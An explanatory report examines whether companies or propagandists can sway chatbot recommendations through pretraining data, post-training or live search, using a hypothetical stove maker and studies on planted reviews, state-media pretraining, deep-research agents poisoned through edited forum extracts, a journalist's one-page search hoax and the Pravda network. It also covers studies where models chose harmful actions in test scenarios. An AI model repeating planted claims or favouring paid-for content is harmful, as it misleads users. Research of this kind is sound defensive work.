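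The team gave Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on little Chinese text, additional pretraining on Chinese documents. Some versions were trained on scripted news, others on state-controlled news that wasn't scripted, and others on ordinary Chinese web pages. All then went through standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80 percent of the time.

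The other Chinese texts had a similar but weaker effect, so the scripted wording itself added to the shift. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country. A model trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still answered that China is an autocratic state.

Unlike the brand experiment, this one examined full answers to open questions, and the effect persisted after post-training. But the conditions made an effect more likely, because the model had little other Chinese text to draw on and the articles were concentrated near the end of training. Waight and colleagues say they can't tell how closely this setup resembles what commercial developers do. They also found that, 75 percent of the time, human raters judged GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable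 when the question was in Chinese than when it was in English. That fits their explanation, but ordinary Chinese writing about China could account for some of the difference.

Few companies could supply a quarter of the text on their subject, and no phone or car maker could. It might be possible for a narrow type of product such as camping stoves, about which a trade association or a determined manufacturer could publish more than everyone else combined.

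### What a brand could expect for its money

Paying a developer would make it easier to reach the amounts of text used in these experiments. However, seven copies of Brackwater's review come to about 8,400 tokens, and the smallest amount that Graf and colleagues planted was 26,000. That amount raised a very small model's score by 3.0 points before fine-tuning and 1.8 afterwards. A buyer who paid for seven copies of one review would therefore have little reason to expect a change in the model's preference.

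A bigger customer's 84 million tokens (seven copies of 10,000 such pages) would be 0.0014 percent of the Olmo 3 mix, slightly more than the lowest rate in the brand experiment. No model in that experiment was trained on that much planted text. The closest, a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 52 million planted tokens, ended up 2.6 points above its clean counterpart after fine-tuning, and with plain prose it showed no gain. If a large commercial model behaved the same way, the 70,000 copies the buyer paid for would have almost no effect.

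A buyer's pages might not affect a model the way the experiment's text did. They could contain thousands of different claims, whereas the experiment repeated 40 passages, and they could dominate a subject that few others write about. A developer could also place them late in training, when a few thousand articles led Llama 2 to express the views of Chinese state media. None of these studies measured how often a model the size of those behind the leading chatbots recommended a little-known brand.

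Only a company that trains chatbots could easily test how much text it takes to change what one recommends. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several different rates, and check which ones remain at the end. A developer could do the same with invented brands, planting glowing reviews of 20 stoves that don't exist and varying the number of copies to see how many it takes before a chatbot recommends one.

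## Whether later training overrides what was learned from the web

In Graf and colleagues' brand experiment, most of a planted preference faded after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. Commercial chatbots go through more post-training, including preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech studied how these later stages affect which brands models recommend.

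### Naming a brand and picking one

In the autumn of 2026, Parikh questioned 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service, from soda to cloud providers. One version of the question asked a model to name a brand, another to choose one, and a third to recommend one. The fourth asked for a recommendation and then added, "Which one would you pick?"

The models usually answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to pick one. The table shows how often the most common answer across all the models changed, and how often each model picked the brand it usually named.

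| Request | Categories with a new most common brand (out of 42) | Answers matching the model's usual named brand |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | 89% |
| Choose | 6 | 73% |
| Recommend | 16 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick | 26 | 31% |

The models named market leaders but picked other brands, such as Firefox instead of Chrome, Singapore Airlines instead of Delta, Aldi instead of Walmart and Signal instead of WhatsApp. Most of the brands they picked were smaller ones with a specialist following, though a few were premium brands such as Hermès. The models also tended to switch to the same brand. The most common brand made up 76 percent of answers when models named one, and 60 to 69 percent in the other versions.

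The models still usually listed the market leader, but its fame gave it little advantage in the final choice. The brand that a model usually named appeared in 83 percent of its recommendation lists and came first in 60 percent of those lists. The model then picked it only 37 percent of the time, not much more than the 30 percent expected from drawing a brand at random from the list.

Developers' own products did not consistently benefit either. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92 percent of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15 percent for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

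### The stage at which the pick changes

To find out when this preference forms, Parikh used three models from the Allen Institute for AI, which had released a copy of each after every stage of training. The models were Olmo 3 7B (7 billion parameters), Olmo 3.1 32B (32 billion) and Tulu 3 8B (8 billion).

A model fresh from pretraining can't reliably answer a request for advice, so Parikh gave models sentences to finish instead. The pretrained Tulu model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Parikh repeated the test for the 16 categories in which models recommended a different brand from the one they named. Wording the sentence as advice made the recommended brand more common in 7 to 10 categories, depending on the model, and less common in at most one. Pretraining had therefore already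 linked some brands to advice, presumably because people who give advice online mention different brands from people who list famous ones.

Parikh then gave every version of each model the same lists of three brands, such as Nike, Brooks and one other, began the model's reply with "I'd pick", and measured the probability that each brand would come next. The table covers the 26 categories in which picking changed the most common brand. Its percentages show how strongly each model favoured the picked brand, such as Brooks, over the named one, such as Nike.

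| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change in preference optimization | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points | 16 to 33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points | 6 to 16 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points | 7 to 25 |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to answer but moved their choice by only four to six points, and not always in the same direction. Preference optimization moved it towards the picked brand in all three models, and reinforcement learning then barely changed it. When Parikh used lists the models had written themselves, the shifts from preference optimization were smaller, at 14, 9 and 14 points.

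In the 16 categories where models picked the same brand that they named, the market leader's share of recommendations did not fall during preference optimization, so this stage did not turn models against big brands in general.

### Where the taste might come from

The preference data contains almost no examples praising Brooks or Firefox, so such examples are unlikely to be the explanation. Parikh searched the 260,000 answer pairs used for Olmo 3 for requests for advice in the 26 categories, and noted the first brand named in each answer. The picked brand came first in three of the better answers and one of the worse ones. In the supervised fine-tuning examples, market leaders came first 43 times and the picked brands only eight times, so copying those examples would have pushed the model toward the market leaders. The search could have missed indirect associations, such as a general preference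 for independent companies.

Later training also changed preferences unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5 percent after pretraining, 27 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 67 percent after preference optimization. Ketchup fell from 72 percent to 6 percent.

Parikh suspects that models pick up the preferences of the models that judge their training answers. For Tulu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the preferred one in each pair. In categories where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the pretrained Tulu model's top choice, Parikh found that preference optimization moved Tulu's choice 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 14.

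That evidence is weak because it comes from one pipeline, and the GPT-4o that Parikh questioned was a later release than the one that rated the answers. Models from different companies also tend to pick the same brands, so a shift towards GPT-4o's favourite may be hard to distinguish from a shift towards every model's favourite. A similar test on the two Olmo models gave shifts of −4 and +3 points, neither clearly different from zero. However, Olmo 3 has no single judge, and no judge rated half of its pairs.

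The timing of the change is also uncertain. Parikh's main test measured probabilities, and a model's written answers can differ from them. When Parikh had the models write out their picks from their own lists, Tulu and the larger Olmo model again changed during preference optimization. Olmo 3 7B, which had shown the biggest change in the main test, rose only from 34 to 36 percent at that stage, then reached 42 percent during reinforcement learning. When asked directly for a recommendation, without a list, the larger Olmo model had already shifted during supervised fine-tuning. These results are stronger evidence that post-training changes the pick than that preference optimization is the stage responsible.

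All three pipelines come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. The questions were short and included no details about the person asking, while a real camper might mention a budget, a destination and back pain. The evidence for the difference between naming and picking is stronger than the evidence for its explanation, because the difference appeared in models from every major developer.

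### What an advertiser's examples teach

A Microsoft study, *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence that how a model treats a brand depends on the ratings the brand receives in training examples. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 700,000 examples to score how well an ad matches a search. Each example contained a search, an ad and a label rating the match, such as good, fair or bad.

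To test for favouritism, they took 2,000 retail ads from searches that didn't mention a company. They swapped the names of six retailers into each ad and left everything else unchanged. Retailer A, a large and well-known company, scored higher than four of the other five. The team then retrained the model in two ways:

- **Removing half of Retailer A's examples at random** left its rank unchanged. Its lead over the other five retailers' average score went from 1.5 points to 1.4.
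- **Removing half of its good and fair examples** eliminated that lead. Retailer A fell below a second competitor and tied with a third.

Wang and colleagues changed the balance of labels by removing favourable examples and keeping the unfavourable ones, without relabelling any ads. In the second test, Retailer A lost its lead because the other retailers' scores rose, while its own score barely moved.

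The gaps are small, and the team reported only one training run of each kind, without a significance test. The model also scores ads rather than recommending products in conversation. Still, the comparison suggests a problem with paying for extra copies of a company's pages, because the number of appearances mattered less in this experiment than the labels attached to them.

The same study complicates the idea that judge models train other models to favor less obvious brands. GPT-4o, which rated Tulu's answers, labelled ads as bad slightly less often when they carried Retailer A's name than when they carried any of the other five names. Both findings can be right, because judging whether an ad fits a search is a different task from judging a chatbot's reply. But GPT-4o does not seem to favor smaller brands in every kind of judgment.

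### What survives post-training

Knowledge of what is famous survives later training well. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appeared in Olmo's training text. They asked the finished chat models which of two items was more popular and turned the answers into rankings. The rankings correlated with the counts at 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model, where 1 would mean identical order.

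The correlation was weaker for rarely mentioned names, but it was still about 0.5 among the 200 least-mentioned products. How often a small manufacturer appears in training text may therefore affect a model's estimate of how well known the manufacturer is. However, the question was about fame, and Parikh found that models from the same families often picked something other than the most famous brand.

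Some broader tendencies from pretraining also persist after fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models and fine-tuned each on the other's instruction data. They tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

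In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning largely set a model's positions on political and moral subjects such as immigration, and that preference optimization with standard data barely changed them. They attributed this to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair usually took similar positions. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, preference optimization could change a model's position, though the size of the change depended on the method.

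That explanation fits Parikh's results poorly, because the picks moved even though the preference data contained hardly any contrasts between brands. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that supervised fine-tuning mattered more than later stages in two of the company's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on safety tests. The team warned against assuming that other models work the same way. The stage that matters most may depend on both the behaviour and the developer's methods. If so, a company buying influence would have to rely on the developer to tell it which stage to pay for.

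The best evidence that planted text can still affect a model after later training comes from documents about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. For some of them, about 1 percent of the training text was added stories and articles about AI systems behaving well. All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization modelled on Olmo 3's. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added text chose the harmful action in 9 percent of test scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the model trained without it.

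Tice and colleagues also got most of the benefit by adding a tenth as much text at the end of pretraining. After post-training, and without the special instruction, that model chose the harmful action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that saw such text throughout pretraining. This supports the idea that text placed late in pretraining would be worth more to a buyer.

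In the reverse experiment, stories about badly behaved AI were added throughout pretraining. They raised the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 51 percent before post-training, but afterwards that model made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. When the team added such stories only towards the end of pretraining, the increase lasted through post-training. The effect of text that conflicts with what a developer rewards can therefore survive post-training, at least when the text comes late in pretraining. If brands work the same way, a developer could not count on post-training to remove a paid preference for a bad stove.

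Few companies could add this much text, however. The main version used 5 billion tokens of added text, about as long as 4 million copies of Brackwater's review, with roughly 2,800 documents for each scenario covered. The tests also offered only two actions, and the team didn't use reinforcement learning.

### Recognition and recommendation

These findings suggest that exposure to a brand in pretraining may lead a model to recognize the brand but not to recommend it. This is an inference, because no experiment has added text about a little-known brand to pretraining and followed both effects through a commercial developer's full training process. But there is evidence that commercial models can recognize a brand without recommending it.

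In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with web search turned off. They asked for up to five brands in each of five categories, repeating each request 40 times per model. Craftsman never appeared among the cordless drills, and L.L.Bean never appeared among the hiking jackets, although both are well-known American brands.

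Malthouse and colleagues then described realistic customers, such as a teacher who needed a tough, affordable jacket for school trips. Craftsman now appeared in 35 percent of the relevant lists and L.L.Bean in 5 percent. When the requests borrowed phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81 and 89 percent. The models had evidently learned about both brands but often left them out when answering an ordinary shopper's question. The last test was less realistic because the marketing phrases strongly hinted at the answer, and it covered only two brands.

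If the inference is right, seven copies of Brackwater's review might help a model describe the stove to someone who already knew its name, while the model kept recommending a rival to everyone else. A company that wanted recommendations would do better to seek access to post-training. Selling that access would conflict more directly with a developer's promise to be helpful than any other kind of sale. If Parikh is right about the judges, Brackwater could pay a developer to have them reward answers that prioritise low weight. The model might then favour its stove without the data naming the company, and an auditor who searched the training data for "Brackwater" would find nothing suspicious.

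The main counter-argument is that post-training has to work with the candidates that pretraining supplies. Tulu's pretrained model already linked Firefox to advice before it was trained to answer questions. The brands that Parikh's models picked, such as Brooks, Signal and Sierra Nevada, are smaller than the market leaders but still well known. A preference for specialist brands can't help a brand that was missing from the model's training data.

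Market data offers some support for this. Malthouse and colleagues found that brands with more Google searches tended to appear more prominently in recommendations, with a correlation of 0.63, while advertising spending added little once they accounted for the other measures. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026), which sampled 50 brands, also reported an association between a brand's size and how often models included it in answers. Neither result shows that more text causes more recommendations, since a popular product attracts searches, discussion and sales for the same reasons.

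Pretraining may also shape the reward models that score answers during post-training, since a reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model that has learned from web text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

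In experiments by Christian and colleagues, about 100,000 preference pairs could largely remove the difference between Gemma and Llama on the values tested, but did not close the gap between either of them and a third model, Qwen. Web text could therefore influence recommendations indirectly, by shaping the model that scores answers. Nobody has shown this for brands, and a company trying to exploit it would have to shift that model's general preferences through a tiny share of its training text.

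The best purchase would therefore depend on how well known a brand already is. Nike would gain little from more copies of its name, because models already name it first and then often pick something else. Brackwater has to become known before a change in which brands the model favors can help it, and it might need to pay for both.

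## Whether live web search matters more than training

To become better known through training, Brackwater would have to publish a lot of text and then wait for a new model. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, got a false claim into chatbots' answers by publishing a single page. He posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It ranked him first, citing a South Dakota contest that he had made up. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, Germain says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Google's Gemini copied the page almost word for word, while Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it.

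Germain also wrote an article about made-up traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. His interviewer searched for them during the recording, and Google's AI summary described two of them as real.

### How to tell search from training

The chatbots in the hot-dog test almost certainly found the page through retrieval, with no change to their weights. Many people nevertheless took the test as proof that anyone can poison training data. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Poisoning AI Training Data* that creating a website is enough, and Gizmodo wrote that companies scrape new pages and feed them into the model without vetting.

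The timing is the best evidence that the chatbots relied on live search rather than training. Because training lags months behind the web, a chatbot already in use is very unlikely to have learned from a page published the day before. Germain could also change the answers by editing the page, which does not alter a finished model's weights. Some chatbots had noted that the article might be a joke, so he added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously.

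Other cases are less clear, but three checks help. One is the delay between a claim's publication and a chatbot repeating it. If the claim first appeared after the model's training data ends, it probably came through search. A long delay is much weaker evidence that the claim came through training, because a search engine may take weeks to list an obscure page.

Another check is whether the answer links to the page. A link is good evidence that the chatbot searched, but a missing link doesn't show that it answered from its weights. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from a group that tracks disinformation, found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations. A link can also mislead, since Germain says the linked page sometimes doesn't contain the information.

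The most direct check is to ask the same question with search turned off, as Malthouse and colleagues did in their brand tests. If the claim disappears, it came through search; otherwise, the model either learned it in training or guessed it. Repeating the question with a few invented names gives a rough idea of how often the model guesses. The check has to use the model version that gave the original answer, because many outlets have now written about Germain's hoax and later models may learn of it in training, probably as a hoax.

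### Forum posts in research reports

Germain chose a subject that nobody else had written about, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested subjects with many competing pages. A deep-research agent is an AI system that runs many searches on a question and writes a report with sources. They found that running many searches often doesn't protect the agent from one bad page, because different questions on a topic tend to lead back to the same few forum threads and videos.

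The team put 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a cable contract, to three open systems. All three used Google results and GPT-4o mini. The researchers changed nothing on the live web. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words, praising an invented product or business, to the short extract from one page that the public could edit or comment on. The chance that a report names the invented product is then

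$$P(\text{named}) = P(\text{page returned}) \times P(\text{named} \mid \text{page returned})$$

| System | Altered page returned | Product named, when page returned | Product named, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The abstract presents the middle column as the share of reports that cited the planted text. The last column better indicates how often a reader would see the invented name.

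When the systems read whole forum threads instead of short extracts, the planted text made up at most 4 percent of what they retrieved. They still named the product in 30 to 53 percent of the reports for which they had retrieved an altered thread.

Results varied widely by topic. An invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 percent of the reports for which the search returned the altered page, depending on the system, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0 to 30 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. For weight-loss supplements, the search never returned the altered page. Each topic had only about 16 questions, so these differences are rough.

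After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of supplement forums reported that people were already trying this. The team then tested one of the systems on 460 questions about supplements, and 46 of its reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

These figures probably overstate the risk for the best commercial products. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, the team chose topics on which people rely on forums, and no moderator had a chance to delete the planted text. The team did not attack commercial systems, because that would have meant publishing falsehoods on the live web, but it did count how often they cited pages from user-generated sites. OpenAI's Deep Research did so only three times in 176 reports, while such pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's equivalent.

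Blocking these sites altogether stopped the attack and lowered an automatic quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But the score may not measure what a report loses when it leaves out people's own experience. A camper would probably rather hear from someone who has used Brackwater's stove in the rain than read only manufacturers' pages.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

People have also confused search with training in a longer argument about Russian propaganda. Pravda, a network of about 150 websites, mass-translates pro-Kremlin material and published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. Their test used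 15 false stories, according to Militarnyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025). The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2 percent of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2 percent.

Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", though they also mentioned web crawlers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) turned this into a claim about training data. At least one developer has acted on that concern by removing the Pravda sites from its model's training data, along with other sites under European Union sanctions (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). Filtering by address is an easy defence against a known network, but it misses copies on other sites, which supplied most of the state-media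 text that Waight and colleagues found.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged NewsGuard's result. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda didn't endorse its claim.

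Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. No chatbot cited Pravda when asked a broad question such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. All 34 citations came from NewsGuard's narrow questions or from equally narrow ones that the team wrote to match Pravda stories. One of these questions was whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. If hardly anyone else has written about those supposed laboratories, a search may return the propaganda first.

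They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for grouping answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it. The second criticism seems to conflict with the figures in The Decoder, which count the two kinds of answer separately.

Later audits suggest that the choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent matched Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported or amplified claims from a single sanctioned Russian outlet, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

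GDI, by contrast, looked for data voids and built its questions around them. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70 percent of its answers, and Mistral Large in 71 percent. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. In one answer, Mistral said yes without qualification. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 20 percent.

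So a chatbot user who asks an ordinary question about the war will rarely get a Pravda story, but one who asks about a detail that only Russian outlets have reported will get one quite often. The data-void explanation fits this pattern well, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it targets them.

But data voids don't explain everything. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6 percent of answers cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. Pravda supplied only 1 percent of the citations to such sources, and most of the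 rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants retrieve sources, partly because the rate didn't rise as the election approached.

None of this is good evidence about whether Pravda's articles have changed a model's weights. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had influenced the models, its sites would have turned up in answers to many kinds of question. But a citation shows what a chatbot found in a search, so a lack of citations is little evidence about training. They also let each chatbot decide whether to search, so it is hard to tell which answers came from the weights. A better test would be to put the same questions, with search off, to models trained before and after the network began publishing in bulk.

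### One page or ten thousand

Gwern would pay to be in the training data, but he has also suggested that influencing a model through training may take more work than doing it through live web search. Training takes many texts, most of which may have no effect, while one page that ranks well in search may be enough.

The results so far support him. Germain's article took 20 minutes to write, while the 10,400 planted passages in Graf and colleagues' brand experiment had little or no lasting effect on the largest model.

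However, Germain had no competition. Gizmodo noted that Google's data showed little or no search interest in his subject. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, then published an article that ranked her first, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He thinks his claim carried more weight in search by then because several blogs had repeated it, and so had he in a BBC article saying it was false.

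A page about the best small camping stove would have to compete with pages from magazines, shops and other manufacturers. Firms spend heavily on this kind of competition, and Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that the conventional search optimization industry is worth more than $80 billion a year. Still, self-promotion often seems to work. Germain described a study of searches for the best product of some kind, in which ChatGPT cited a list where a company had ranked itself first about 44 percent of the time.

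A company can also lose an advantage gained through search more easily than one gained through training. Gizmodo later found that Google had stopped naming Germain and that ChatGPT, when pressed, called the claim fake. A search company can demote a page in a day, a rival can outrank it, and the page goes offline if its owner lets the website lapse. A preference in the weights can last as long as the model, and may return in the next model if the training corpus contains the same text. But this durability matters little if post-training has already removed most of the preference.

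Removing the offending sites from search doesn't always remove the claim from the answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers drawing on them fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But about as many answers still agreed with the contested claims (10 and 13 in the two conditions). Other websites may have carried the same claims, or Claude may have supplied them itself, but the sample is too small to tell.

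### What training still affects

Training matters most when a chatbot answers without searching. There seem to be no recent public figures for how often the main assistants search, but a simple calculation shows why it matters. Let $s$ be the share of stove questions for which an assistant searches, $r$ the chance that a search returns Brackwater's page, and $m$ the chance that the answer then recommends the stove because of the page. Let $\Delta$ be the increase in recommendations that training produces when the assistant doesn't search. Search adds more recommendations than training when

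$$s\,r\,m > (1-s)\,\Delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + rm}$$

Suppose that training raises recommendations from 3 to 5 in every 100, so $\Delta$ is 0.02. If a search returns the page 10 percent of the time and the page changes 40 percent of those answers, $rm$ is 0.04. Search then matters more if the assistant runs one for over a third of stove questions. These numbers are invented, and the 10 percent is optimistic for a small company. If only 1 percent of searches returned the page, the assistant would have to search on over five-sixths of the questions for search to matter more.

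The formula assumes that training has no effect once a chatbot searches, which is probably wrong because the model writes the search query. If it already associates Brackwater with small stoves, it may search for the company by name and find pages that a general query would miss.

Studies of Russian sources show that the wording of a question can change what a chatbot finds. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested how chatbots handled questions about the war in Ukraine. The Insider reported that the chatbots referred to Russian sources in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent for biased questions and 24 percent for openly manipulative ones. The slant came from the questions. It seems plausible that a model trained on slanted text would write slanted search queries of its own, with a similar effect, but these figures don't measure that.

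Training also affects what a model does with a page it finds. Claude and Mistral repeated contested claims about equally often in GDI's test, but Claude was three times as likely to flag or contradict them. Developers' instructions and search tools could account for some of that difference. But in the deep-research study, the same model treated an invented roadside-assistance service and an invented cryptocurrency very differently. A model that has learned to associate unknown cryptocurrencies with fraud may distrust a forum post praising one. If models had learned that Brackwater publishes reliable measurements, its page might do better in a close comparison with a rival's.

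### When a publisher should care about each route

Most publishers should think about search before training. A small manufacturer with a new stove can't wait for the next language model, because it needs chatbots to give the current price and the correct weight. It should keep an accurate page online, let search crawlers reach it, and check the main assistants' answers about the stove. It should also look at the forum threads those assistants cite, since a stranger's comment there may affect the answers as much as its own page does. If a chatbot repeats an error from one of these pages, getting the page corrected may fix the answer within days.

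News organizations have even more reason to care about retrieval, because no finished model was trained on today's news. Data voids also give them a public-interest reason to cover obscure claims. A short, clear report that Russia has not taken Volnoye would give chatbots a source other than Russian state media.

Training deserves more attention from people whose work isn't tied to a date or a product name. An essayist like Gwern wants models to bring up an idea without being asked, and a search engine can't make them do that. Training also matters to anyone whose readers use models without a search tool, as many people do when running open models on their own computers. Governments, and perhaps large trade associations, can publish enough to affect both training and search results.

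For Brackwater, the two routes mostly require the same work. A clear page with dated measurements can rank in search this month and enter a training corpus later at no extra cost. Paying a developer for extra weight would make sense only if assistants often recommended stoves without searching and Brackwater could check whether the payment had changed their answers.
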